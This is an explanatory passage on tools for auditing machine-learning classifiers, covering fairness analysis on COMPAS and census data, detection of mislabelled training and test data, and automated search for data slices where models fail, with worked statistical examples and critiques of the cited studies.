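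Cabrera and colleagues demonstrated the tool on COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. A later study found its scores well calibrated, so a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants. Both findings can be true because the two groups have different base rates of reoffending.

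In FairVis, Black men had a false positive rate of 43%, compared with an average of about 29%. Their base rate was almost 60%, and that of white men was just over 40%. Cabrera and colleagues thought this result deserved further inquiry because the two groups' false positive rates differed far more than their base rates. That is a weak reason, because in the formula above the false positive rate is proportional to p / (1 − p), which is 1.5 at a base rate of 60% and 0.67 at 40%. With equal precision and recall, the false positive rate for Black men would be more than twice that for white men. A large gap is therefore not a sign that the model has some further fault, though it still matters to the people wrongly marked as risks.

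The base rates are questionable because the labels record whether the police arrested someone again within two years. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the labels overstate the difference in offending, which affects every measure that relies on them.

The tool also suggested a cluster of 249 people, mostly white women charged with felonies, with a false positive rate of 39%. Not every member fits that description, so a user would need to create the exact group and check its rate before drawing any conclusions about white women charged with felonies.

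A second case, on census records, shows why accuracy is a poor measure of fairness. A neural network that predicted income was almost 10 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, yet its precision and recall were lower for women. Base rates probably explain this, because high accuracy is easier to reach when one label is much more common. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) reports that 12% of women and 31% of men in a sample of the same data earned more than $50,000.

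FairVis then suggested a cluster mainly of married women, with 71% accuracy, compared with 85% overall. A similar group with low accuracy had only 44 members, so chance could have affected the result. Cabrera and colleagues had not tested whether the suggested groups were ones people would consider important. Suggestions may also discourage further searching. In *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness*, Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski (2021) observed that people got quick, satisfying answers from recommendations but saw less of the information, while tools for free exploration led them to form and test more hypotheses.

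### How many people a fairness finding rests on

Gleicher and colleagues used Boxer on the same records to show that a general comparison tool can also check fairness. They held out 20% of 6,172 records and compared three classifiers that predict reoffending: a random forest and two hand-tuned variants. One variant, C3, scored best on every aggregate metric.

They selected white people in one colour and Black people in the other. C3 was about equally accurate for both groups but made different errors. It missed many white people who reoffended (high precision, low recall) and wrongly flagged many Black people who did not (high recall, low precision). The other two classifiers made more errors but spread them more evenly.

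Gleicher and colleagues then looked at Black women separately. C3 had a recall of zero for them, meaning that it flagged none of those who went on to reoffend. Gleicher and colleagues don't state how many women this was, but it can be estimated. Ning and colleagues count 549 Black women in the dataset, so a random 20% would include about 110. Recall depends only on those who reoffended, which would be about 40 women if they reoffended at the same 36% rate as all the Black and white women in the data.

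C3's recall of zero is informative even though the group has only 40 women. If C3 could find even 10% of such women, it would have about a 1.5% chance of missing all 40. A recall of 30% for one classifier and 40% for another would be much weaker evidence of a difference, because the gap would be only four women.

The finding also reverses the pattern for Black people as a whole, whom C3 flagged too often, so a user who had looked only at race would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Black women. Whether zero recall harms the Black women who reoffended depends on how the predictions are used. They would avoid jail if a positive prediction meant jail, but would miss out on support if it meant a place on a support programme.

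Ning and colleagues developed a package for the programming language R that also works from stored results. It produces fixed charts and tables rather than an interactive display, and is less suited than some other packages to comparing several models. Its developers tried it on the 5,278 Black and white people in the same dataset, using a simple model based on age, earlier offences and the current charge. The table gives each group's difference from white men in percentage points. The balanced error rate is the average of the false positive rate and the share of reoffenders that the model missed.

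| | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +24.2 | +19.4 | −2.4 |
| Black women | +17.3 | +13.0 | −2.1 |
| White women | −9.6 | −2.6 | +3.5 |

By the balanced error rate, the model did slightly better for Black men than for white men. That is because it missed far fewer of those who reoffended, which outweighed the many more it wrongly flagged. Someone worried about wrongful detention would object to averaging the two. (All these figures come from the model's own training data.)

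The package also checks calibration in each group. This mattered in a second case, where a model predicted whether the heart of a patient in cardiac arrest would start beating again. Recall and false positive rates differed by about 4 percentage points or less between white patients and any other group, but the model clearly underestimated the chances of Asian patients. Their hearts restarted in 59% of cases, compared with 45% for white patients and 33% for Black patients, yet the predicted probabilities were similar for all groups. Ning and colleagues leave open whether developers should build these differences into the model or treat them as the result of bias that the model should help correct.

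### Similar people, different rankings

Group averages can also hide unequal treatment of similar people. *FairSight* (Ahn and Lin, 2019) checks for this in rankings, such as a list of loan applicants ordered by predicted creditworthiness. Any classifier that outputs a score can produce such a ranking.

FairSight measures how alike people are from their features and finds each person's four nearest neighbours. If the ranking treats similar people similarly, the neighbours should be close together in it. The score for one person is:

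1 − (average difference in rank from the four neighbours) / (number of people ranked)

If an applicant ranks 50th out of 250 and their neighbours rank 60th, 70th, 150th and 200th, the average difference is 70, so the score is 1 − 70 / 250 = 0.72. A second version of the formula keeps the sign of the differences, which shows whether the applicant ranks above or below similar people. Averaging the first score over everyone gives a score for the whole ranking.

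In Ahn and Lin's demonstration, an imaginary analyst ranks 250 loan applicants, half of them women, and plans to accept the top 45. She measures group fairness as the ratio of women's results to men's, with each group's result based on its creditworthy members in the top 45 and higher places given more weight. A ratio of 1 means the results are equal, and hers starts at 0.3. She removes sex from the data. She then removes marital status, because almost all the men were single and most of the women were married or divorced. Removing both raises the ratio to 0.53. Removing the state of the applicant's bank account raises it to about 0.6, and switching to a training method designed for fairness raises it to 1.26.

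Ahn and Lin present the last result as a clear improvement, and the ranking also became better at picking creditworthy people. But a ratio of 1.26 means the ranking favours women about as much as a ratio of 0.79 would favour men. The individual score is also flawed, because FairSight measures similarity using only the features the analyst has kept. After she removed account status, two applicants who differed only in that feature counted as identical, so the score could change even if the ranking did not.

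### Looking for the cause of a difference

An objection to all these measures is that they show a disparity without showing what caused it or whether it is wrong. Ghai and Mueller give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants were admitted. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments, and after researchers allowed for this, they found a small bias in favour of women. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) argue in *Interventional Fairness* that fairness measures based on correlations are open to this kind of error, known as Simpson's paradox.

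One remedy is to compare similar people. CoFact, a tool described in the survey *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023), divides people into those who meet a condition, those who don't but are otherwise similar, and the rest. If the first two groups have similar outcomes and the third group's outcomes differ, the condition is probably not the cause of the difference.

Wang and colleagues built DiscriLens on a similar idea. They distinguish "resolving" attributes, which justify a difference in outcome, from "proxy" attributes, which merely stand in for a protected one. In college admissions, the subject someone applies to study might be resolving, while a postcode that closely tracks race would be a proxy. The tool works in three stages:

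1. An algorithm searches the data for attributes that seem to influence the outcome directly. The user corrects this list and removes any proxies.
2. A second algorithm finds combinations of attribute values that go with a particular prediction.
3. For each combination that includes all the resolving attributes and no proxies, the tool subtracts the rate of positive predictions in the unprotected group from the rate in the protected group. It keeps the combinations where the difference is larger, in either direction, than a threshold set by the user.

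Wang and colleagues tried this with a professor and two machine-learning experts, on six classifiers that predicted whether students would get high marks. They set the threshold at 25 percentage points. The professor accepted four resolving attributes, including days of absence and which parent was responsible for the student. On the training data, the most accurate classifier then showed no discrimination by sex. When he removed those two attributes, discriminatory combinations appeared. The predictions were the same both times, so the result changed only because he accepted fewer attributes as good reasons for a difference.

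On new students, the same classifier did treat some groups unequally, mostly to the disadvantage of men, and only among students absent for more than seven days. A random forest had four of the first classifier's five discriminatory combinations, plus others, so one of the experts preferred the first classifier for its fairness as well as its accuracy. Logistic regression and a support vector machine discriminated against different groups, so choosing between them would have meant deciding which students mattered more.

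*Silva* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2020) displays a set of fairness measures next to a causal graph of the attributes, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It also recommends what to examine, and Yan and colleagues designed the graph to let users ask what-if questions. Someone studying pay could follow the arrows from sex to working hours and then to income.

Silva helps users find possible sources of bias, and D-BIAS also lets them change the data. D-BIAS first infers a causal graph and estimates the strength of each arrow with linear models. The user corrects the graph, lists all the paths between two attributes, such as from sex to income, and weakens or deletes the arrows that seem unfair. The tool then simulates new values for every attribute that the changes affect and trains a classifier on the resulting data.

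Ghai and Mueller tested this on 3,000 census records. They deleted the arrows from sex to marital status, type of employer and working hours, but kept the one from working hours to income, which they considered acceptable. In the simulated data, 21% of women earned over $50,000 instead of 12%, and the gap between men and women fell from 19 percentage points to 6. The difference in their false positive rates fell from 22.5 points to 1.9. Accuracy dropped from 82% to 75%, but they measured it against the original incomes, so some of the errors are cases where the new classifier no longer reproduces the old gap.

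The measures did not always change by similar amounts. On the reoffending data, the racial gap in false positive rates fell from 16.9 points to 1.6, while the gap in statistical parity fell only from 12.1 to 11.1.

These results depend on how accurate the graph is. In the census data, the algorithm wrongly made marital status a cause of sex, and Ghai and Mueller had to reverse the arrow. In the reoffending data, it made age a cause of race, because the white people in the sample happened to be older. Other mistakes would be harder to spot, and an important cause may be missing from the data. Users can also make inequality worse with the tool. Ghai and Mueller widened the income gap from 19 points to 37 by strengthening two arrows. They recommend choosing users responsibly and keeping a log of the changes those users make.

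Answering questions about causes and remedies takes more than the stored results that a black-box comparison needs:

| Tool | Needed beyond inputs, correct labels and predictions |
|---|---|
| FairVis | Nothing |
| Boxer | Nothing |
| seeBias | Nothing, though calibration charts require probabilities or scores |
| FairSight | Training data and the ability to train new models |
| DiscriLens | Training data, a model to run, and a choice of resolving attributes |
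| Silva | A causal graph |
| D-BIAS | A causal graph and the ability to train new models |

An outsider who has only a company's past decisions could therefore use the first three tools to document a disparity, but would struggle to remove it with D-BIAS.

### Who decides what is unfair

A causal graph makes the moral judgement easier to see because someone has to mark particular arrows as unfair, but that person still has to make the judgement. The professor who tried DiscriLens warned that "two analysts might draw opposite conclusions." Some designers have responded by involving more people. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, developed with human-resources staff, that lets users decide how much weight to give each of four fairness measures.

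*FAIRPLAY* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turns D-BIAS into a game for five players with different interests in a hiring decision: an employer, a manager, a co-worker, a union representative and a hiring agency. Each player chooses the kinds of candidate they want hired. They then take turns strengthening or weakening arrows in a shared causal graph, and charts show how each change affects everyone's goals. After each round the players vote on whether to stop, and the game continues if anyone objects.

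Four groups of volunteers played it with data on 4,000 invented job candidates. All four reached agreement, after five, two, three and three rounds, and every player ended closer to their goals than they had started. The researchers had assigned those goals in the first three groups, and people may compromise more easily on views that are not their own. But the fourth group, whose members had experience of the roles and set their own goals, also reached agreement.

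The players could agree on a result that was unfair to the job candidates. The game did not show players the standard fairness measures, which the researchers recorded separately, and none of the five roles represented the candidates.

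## Worked cases: finding wrong labels in the data

Accuracy, recall and most fairness measures compare predictions with the ground-truth labels, so they are only as reliable as those labels. If a test photograph of a frog is labelled "cat", predicting "frog" counts as an error and predicting "cat" counts as correct. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier has a measured accuracy of 97%.

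A classifier trained on wrong labels may misclassify new inputs. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, measured this effect with satellite data on land cover. They swapped some training labels between easily confused types of vegetation and left the test labels unchanged. A decision tree's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.1% when 3.5% of the training labels were wrong, and to 67.0% when 29.4% were.

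### Verifying a few labels and spreading the corrections

Xiang, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data*, describe DataDebugger, a tool that uses a few hundred verified labels to correct tens of thousands of others. They demonstrated it on 37,497 photographs of clothes in 14 categories. The labels came from sellers' descriptions on shopping websites, and only 61.73% were right. The work goes in rounds of four steps:

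1. The tool draws a map that places similar images close together and colours each by its label. The map starts with a sample, and the user zooms in to see more. The sampling favours images whose neighbours mostly have other labels, because those labels are suspect.
2. The user picks images from the map or accepts the tool's suggestions, then checks their labels and corrects any that are wrong. These images become "trusted items".
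3. An algorithm looks for new labels for the whole dataset, such that a classifier trained on them would get the trusted items right. It minimises the sum of three terms: the classifier's loss on the trusted items, its loss on all items under their new labels, and a penalty for changing labels. (Loss measures how badly a classifier's predictions fit a set of labels.)
4. The tool redraws the map, and the user looks for areas that still seem wrong.

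A machine-learning expert who already worked with these data went through four rounds. In the first, he checked 100 suggested images and corrected more than a third of them, and the algorithm then changed 7,961 labels. It wrongly relabelled one cluster of jackets as down coats because the cluster contained no trusted items, so he added some. Later he found a cluster of down coats labelled as vests and corrected three of them as examples for the algorithm.

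After the expert checked 306 images he had chosen on the map, less than 1% of the total, 75.02% of all labels were right. When he checked the same number of images chosen automatically, 72.44% of all labels were right. Automatic selection therefore achieved most of the improvement, and choosing images on the map added 2.6 percentage points, or about 970 images. Only one expert used each method, and only once, so other people might gain more or less.

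Spreading corrections also creates errors. The 7,961 changes in the first round raised the number of correct labels by only about 2,800, so many of the changes must have replaced a correct label or swapped one wrong label for another. In a test on handwritten digits with 10% wrong labels, the algorithm made 875 changes, and 573 were correct. A quarter of the clothing labels were still wrong at the end, which may be tolerable in training data but not in a test set.

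Gleicher and colleagues list this work among black-box methods, but the description fits only loosely. For the clothing images, the map and the algorithm used 4,096 features from an inner layer of VGG-16, an existing image-recognition network. The algorithm also fits its own linear classifier to the data. It does not use predictions from the classifiers that a user wants to compare, so people can clean their data before training any of them.

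### Starting from one classifier's disagreements

Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, start from a classifier trained on the doubtful labels. If most labels are right, the classifier should often recover the true label of a mislabelled image. The user therefore reviews only images where the prediction and the label differ. The tool scores three kinds of problem:

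| Problem | Score |
|---|---|
| A labeller confuses two classes throughout, such as geese and ducks | Number of images with that combination of label and prediction |
| A labeller gets a single image wrong | (highest probability + 1 − probability of the given label) / 2 |
| The dataset contains near-duplicates | Similarity between two images with the same prediction |

If a classifier gives an image labelled "cat" a probability of 0.90 for "frog" and 0.04 for "cat", the second score is (0.90 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.93.

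The user sees a list instead of a confusion matrix, with the labels and predictions that disagree most often at the top. Opening an entry shows its images on a map, with similar images close together. The user confirms or changes labels, one at a time or in groups, and those images then disappear. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a frog labelled "cat" stood out on the map after the user removed some other outliers.

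Bäuerle and colleagues put 3,330 wrong labels into MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The classifier disagreed with about 4,000 labels. Ten people, only two of whom had experience with neural networks, used the tool for 15 minutes each and reduced the number of wrong labels to 477 on average. They made few apparent mistakes, and some of these corrected real errors in MNIST.

The test was favourable, though, because all but five of the wrong labels came from mass swaps, such as 1,400 nines labelled "six", which users could fix in groups. The average does not show whether people found the five single errors. Bäuerle and colleagues report that validation accuracy rose from 94.37% to 99.05% after they retrained the classifier on the corrected data. But the planted errors made up 4.8% of the labels, so even a classifier that identified every digit correctly would have scored only about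 95.2% before the correction. Most of the increase probably came from scoring against better labels.

This tool is closer to black-box than DataDebugger is. Its scores need only the images, labels and predicted probabilities, and retraining is optional. The map can use raw pixels, but Bäuerle and colleagues based theirs on saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a network's output and usually require access to the network's internals.

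The tool cannot reveal a wrong label that the classifier has learned to reproduce. This is a serious risk here because the classifier predicts labels for the same images it trained on. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) notes that the usual signals disappear once a model has fitted a wrong label. It proposes looking inside the model at its gradients, which indicate how the parameters would have to change to fit a label better. Removing the examples flagged by this method and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average, whereas removing the same number of random examples did not.

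Black-box methods can use cross-validation to reduce the problem, splitting the data into parts and predicting each part's labels with a classifier trained on the others. This requires extra training but no access to the classifier's internals.

### When several classifiers reject the same label

Brodley and Friedl used cross-validation with several learning algorithms at once. Their "majority filter" discards an item if more than half of the classifiers reject its label, and their "consensus filter" does so only if all of them do. Suppose that three classifiers each reject 10% of right labels and accept 20% of wrong ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

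| | One classifier | Majority of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels rejected | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 20% | 10.4% | 48.8% |

Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce and the majority filter when they are plentiful. Boxer's bar for instances that every classifier got wrong works like a consensus filter, except that a person then inspects the instances and decides what to do.

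With more than two possible labels, the evidence of a wrong label is stronger if the classifiers also agree on what the label should be. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 items, 3% are mislabelled, and the classifiers agree on one other label for 80% of the mislabelled items and 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

| | Wrong label | Right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
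| Flagged items | 240 | 194 | 434 |

About 55% of flagged items (240 of 434) are mislabelled, compared with 3% of all items. A reviewer who checks the 434 flagged items finds four fifths of the errors. If only 1% of labels were wrong, the share of flagged items that are mislabelled would fall to 29%, so most flags would be false alarms.

The result also depends on how much the classifiers' errors overlap. Suppose there are two possible labels and three classifiers, each wrong on 10% of the 9,700 correctly labelled items. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on about 10 of those items. If they always err on the same items, that number is 970. With 240 mislabelled items also flagged in each case, 96% of the flags are right in the first case and 20% in the second. Classifiers with similar designs or training data are likely to be nearer the second case, so adding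 another of the same kind provides little new evidence.

Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate in that study, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If such models all disagree with an official answer, they may be making the same error.

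Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, try to allow for this. They collected the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, leaving out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar. If the official answer to a hard question is correct, stronger models should agree with it more often than weaker ones. If they agree with it less often, the official answer is suspect. Land and Bikel score each question by how much better the second pattern fits the models' answers than the first.

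Of the 200 questions with the highest scores, 95% had wrong official answers. Ranking questions by the share of models that disagreed gave 73.5% with all models and 91.5% with only the ten strongest. However, GPT-5.4 judged each official answer by combining the judgements of several strong models, so a mistake shared by strong models would count as a success. Land and Bikel also read flagged questions themselves and found recurring causes, such as errors copied from older datasets and questions with no single best answer.

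### Automatic detection

Confident learning finds suspects with one classifier and no visual display. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Obtain predicted probabilities for every item by cross-validation.
2. For each label, take the items that have it and average the probability that the classifier gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
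3. Find the labels whose probability for an item reaches their threshold, and choose the most probable of them. If it differs from the given label, flag the item.

Suppose images labelled "dog" receive an average probability of 0.8 for "dog". The method flags an image labelled "fox" if its probability for "dog" is 0.85, but not if it is 0.7, even though "dog" is still the most likely label. Each label has its own threshold because a classifier may be more confident about some labels than others.

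Confident learning doesn't need access to a classifier's internals, but its theory assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on an item's true class. People are more likely to mislabel a blurred or unusual image. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match well with those that people recognised.

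Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used datasets. Five online workers reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a random sample of the flags for the two largest datasets. They confirmed 51% of the flags on average, close to the 55% in the example above, but only 15 of 100 in MNIST, the cleanest dataset. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average.

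The true share of wrong labels may be much higher, because the automatic filter missed many errors. Experts reviewed 1,934 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found wrong labels on 41% of the images the filter had flagged and 16% of the others. Since the filter did not flag 89% of ImageNet's test images, the total error rate would be about 20%, and the filter would have missed roughly 70% of the errors. In over half of the missed cases, though, both the given label and the alternative fitted the image.

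Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. On just the images with corrected labels, however, switching from the original labels to the new ones moved ResNet-18 from last place to first and the top model to 29th. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. The way the images were selected may partly explain the reversal, because the researchers used predictions from ResNet-50, a network related to ResNet-18, to pick the images and propose new labels. ResNet-50 rose to second place.

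The same bias can affect a comparison between the imaginary classifiers A and B, which each classified 900 of 1,000 instances correctly. Suppose reviewers check only the 60 instances that A alone got wrong and find that 20 have wrong labels. With two possible labels, the corrections raise A's score to 920 and lower B's to 880, although nobody has checked the instances that B alone got wrong. A fair check would cover every instance where either classifier disagrees with the label, plus a random sample of those where both agree with it.

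The random sample is needed because classifiers can learn systematic labelling errors. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 documents in a standard collection of scanned pages and judged 10.5% of the labels wrong. The best reported accuracy on this collection is 98.8%. If the test set is typical, a classifier that was always right would score only about 89.5%, so the leading model must be reproducing most of the wrong labels. It disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels, so even if the label were wrong in every such case, checking them all would find only about one error in nine.

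### What reviewers add and cost

People can decide what a label should mean, which counting disagreements cannot do. The scanned documents were originally released without category definitions, so Larson and Leach had to supply criteria before they could call a label wrong. By those criteria, 31.3% of the labels in the "letter" category and 1.5% in "resume" were wrong.

In the ImageNet audit, online workers spent about 5 seconds judging each image and the experts 67. At those speeds, having five workers check the 5,440 flagged images takes about 38 hours, while having two experts check all 50,000 would take over 1,800. The online workers also tended to accept the suggested correction when experts thought that neither label fitted. *A simulation-based approach for quantifying the impact of interactive label correction* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates reviewers who never make mistakes,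 so its results are an upper limit on what real people could achieve.

Language models can now do some of the reviewing, but the results depend on which model is used. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used them to check a test set of 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies, in which people had chosen the better reply. An automatic method flagged 450 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the human label wrong in 191 of them. At least two of the three models used, each from a different company, marked the label wrong in 118 pairs, and all three did so in only 38.

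## Computational experiments: searching for feature combinations where a model fails

A classifier may do well on young applicants and on applicants with short credit histories but badly on people who are both. Such combinations are hard to find by hand because there are so many to check. Take a dataset of 10,000 instances with 20 features, each with five possible values:

| Features combined | Ways to choose the features | Value combinations per choice | Subsets | Average subset size |
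|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 5 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Two | 190 | 25 | 4,750 | 400 |
| Three | 1,140 | 125 | 142,500 | 80 |

That makes 147,350 subsets. A computer can test them all, but a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20, so it would flag about 7,400 subsets even if the classifier did equally well on all of them. A search program therefore has to find candidate subsets and also separate real failures from chance. Researchers often call the subsets it looks for slices, meaning that they share a property people can describe, such as "under 25 with a short credit history".

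### Separating real failures from chance

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of all instances. A subset of 80 would then have about 8 errors on average, and a single test at the 5% level would flag it if it had 14 or more. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. With 147,350 tests, the subset would need at least 25 errors to be flagged, so the search would miss many real problems. If the classifier's true error rate in the subset were 20%, twice the overall rate, a sample of 80 would contain 25 or more errors only about 1% of the time.

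The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged subsets. This suits a search whose results a person will check anyway.

Another safeguard is to search one part of the data and confirm the findings on another. If someone retested all 7,400 chance findings on new data at the 5% level, about 370 would pass again. If they retested only the 20 most interesting, about one would pass. But splitting the data makes small subsets even smaller.

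An error rate measured on a small subset is imprecise. With 12 errors in 80 instances, the measured rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 24%. With 120 errors in 800 instances, the rate is also 15%, and the interval runs from about 13% to 18%. These intervals assume that the user chose the subset before seeing its results. If a program picked the subset as the worst of thousands, the true error rate is probably lower than the measured one.

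### User-defined subsets and automatic search

A user can avoid most of this problem by testing only a few subsets chosen in advance. MLCube, which Kahng, Fang and Chau presented in 2016, supports this approach. The user defines subsets by setting conditions on features, and the tool calculates metrics and compares models for each subset.

This approach is limited because people mostly check what they already suspect. For *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) interviewed an expert in algorithmic fairness whose medical data had thousands of diagnosis codes. The expert's team chose codes that earlier research had linked to disparities, so it was unlikely to find unreported disparities.

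Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, searches automatically. One version fits a decision tree to the classifier's errors. The more thorough version works like this:

1. Divide numerical features into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29, so that every slice is a list of simple conditions.
2. Start with slices that have one condition. Compare the classifier's average loss inside the slice with its average loss on all other instances.
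3. Keep a slice if the loss inside is significantly higher and the difference is large enough.
4. Add further conditions to the remaining slices and test again, until there are as many results as the user asked for.

The tool puts slices with the fewest conditions first, and larger slices before smaller ones. It measures the size of the difference as:

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

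A value of 1 means the averages differ by about one standard deviation. Slice Finder needs this measure as well as a significance test because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough slice.

A random forest that predicted income from census data had an average loss of 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations. The effect size was larger for men (0.28) than for professionals (0.18) because it compares each group's loss with the loss for everyone outside the group, which was only 0.22 for women but about 0.33 for people in other occupations.

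Chung and colleagues point out that eight tests at the 5% level already carry a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Slice Finder limits false alarms with alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget. A test that finds nothing uses up some of the budget, and each discovery adds to it.

The same search can compare two classifiers if the program subtracts one model's loss from the other's. For the imaginary classifiers A and B, with each error counted as a loss of 1, the average difference is zero overall but 0.25 among people under 25. A search for slices with a large difference could find this group even if nobody suspected that age mattered.

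Slice Finder can miss a worse slice inside one it has already reported. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of young people, made up of 5% of young men and 35% of young women. If "young" qualifies, the tool does not go on to report "young women". Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, make this criticism and describe a method, known as DivExplorer, that examines every sufficiently large group:

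1. The user sets a minimum group size, as a share of the dataset.
2. An algorithm lists every combination of feature values that meets the minimum. Adding a condition can never make a group larger, so once a group is too small, the algorithm skips all its subgroups.
3. For each group, the program subtracts the metric for the whole dataset from the metric for the group. This difference is the group's divergence.
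4. The program works out how much each condition contributes to the divergence.

The last step uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. Suppose the false positive rate is 10 points above average for young people, 20 points for people with many earlier offences, and 50 points for people who are both. Youth adds 10 points if it is counted first and 30 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 20. Earlier offences add 20 or 40, so their share is 30, and the two shares add up to the full 50 points.

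Pastor and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data, counting a high risk score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The false positive rate was 9% overall but 68% among men under 25 with more than three earlier offences. Youth and earlier offences contributed about equally to this increase, and being male contributed little. Among white people over 45 charged with misdemeanours, COMPAS missed everyone who reoffended, compared with 70% of reoffenders overall.

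Each group in these results had to include at least about 100 people, but its false positive rate may be based on far fewer, because the rate excludes everyone who reoffended.

DivExplorer can process 100,000 groups in about a dozen seconds, but many of its results overlap. For example, the second-highest false positive rate was for people under 25 with more than three earlier offences, a group that includes all the men who make up the top-ranked group. The algorithm in *AutoSlicer* (2022) reduces this overlap by skipping subgroups of slices it has already found significant, but this again risks missing a worse slice inside them. When it adds conditions, it starts with the most statistically significant candidates.

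Gleicher and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Ma, Xie and colleagues when discussing feature combinations, but that paper is meant to help analysts understand how vulnerable a model is to deliberate manipulation.

### Divisi: approximate search with a person in charge

Exhaustive searches become slow when data have many features. With 100 features of two values each, there are already 1.3 million combinations of up to three. Divisi searches only some of them:

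1. Split the data into a discovery set for the search and an evaluation set for checking the results.
2. Draw a random sample of instances, 100 by default. The user can restrict the sample to errors.
3. For each sampled instance, score every single condition that it meets and keep the best 50 by each criterion.
4. Add another condition that the instance also meets, drop slices with less than 1% of the data, and again keep the best 50. Stop at three conditions.
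5. Show the metrics for the resulting slices on the evaluation set.

In the example with 20 features, each instance has one value per feature, so it matches only 1,350 of the 147,350 combinations. The sample is also likely to include members of any large slice, however big the dataset is. A sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one member of a slice that contains 5% of all instances, and a 63% chance for a slice that contains 1%. Sampling only from the errors raises the chance for slices that contain many errors.

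The program may miss the slice even if it samples one of the slice's members. In a dataset with thousands of features, step 3 discards most single conditions, which may include two that seem harmless separately but cause failures together.

Most earlier tools use a single definition of a bad slice, whereas Divisi lets users weight several criteria and immediately reorders the list. The main criteria are a slice's error rate and its coverage, the share of all errors that fall inside it. Users can also favour slices that have simple rules, are a particular size, or have only conditions that make a difference. In census data, for example, one slice contained married people with no capital gains or losses. It made up 38% of the data and had an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 11.6% overall, so it must have covered about 83% of all errors. A tiny slice with a 60% error rate would rank higher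 by error rate but contain far fewer errors.

Users can switch off a condition or edit its value to see how the metrics change. A "Subgroup Map" shows how slices overlap. It places similar instances near each other, merges neighbours with the same properties into bubbles and fills in the bubbles that represent errors. Coloured borders show which of the selected slices a bubble belongs to. If some errors lie outside every selected slice, users can draw a line around them and search only that area. The map reduces many features to two dimensions, so distances on it are approximate.

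Sivaraman and colleagues compared Divisi with two exhaustive methods, one similar to Slice Finder and one based on DivExplorer. They used 48,000 census records with 12 features, 129,000 airline surveys with 22, and 200,000 restaurant and business reviews with 2,000. On the first two datasets, Divisi took about as long as the Slice Finder method. On the reviews, it was up to 100 times faster, and the DivExplorer method ran out of memory. They measured accuracy as the share of the exhaustive methods' top results that Divisi also found. This share generally rose when Divisi sampled more instances or looked only for larger slices. The test measures how well Divisi approximates a full search, but not whether the slices reflect real weaknesses, since the exhaustive methods can also pick up chance patterns.

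Thirteen data scientists then tried Divisi for about an hour each, thinking aloud as they worked. They analysed the airline surveys, looking first for groups of dissatisfied passengers and then for groups where a classifier wrongly predicted satisfaction. The classifier was wrong 4.8% of the time. Nine of the 13 had analysed subgroups before, but none had used a tool made for it.

All participants quickly found groups with high dissatisfaction and groups with many prediction errors. Four had expected flight delays to be a major cause of dissatisfaction, but delays rarely appeared in the results. One of the four checked this by creating a slice for long delays and comparing it with the other slices. In the second task, many participants noticed that the classifier often failed on passengers outside the loyalty programme or with several neutral ratings.

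Participants wanted different things from a slice. Eleven ranked slices by the rate of dissatisfaction or error, and seven also spent time on coverage. One wanted slices with simple rules, a high error rate and about 10% of the data.

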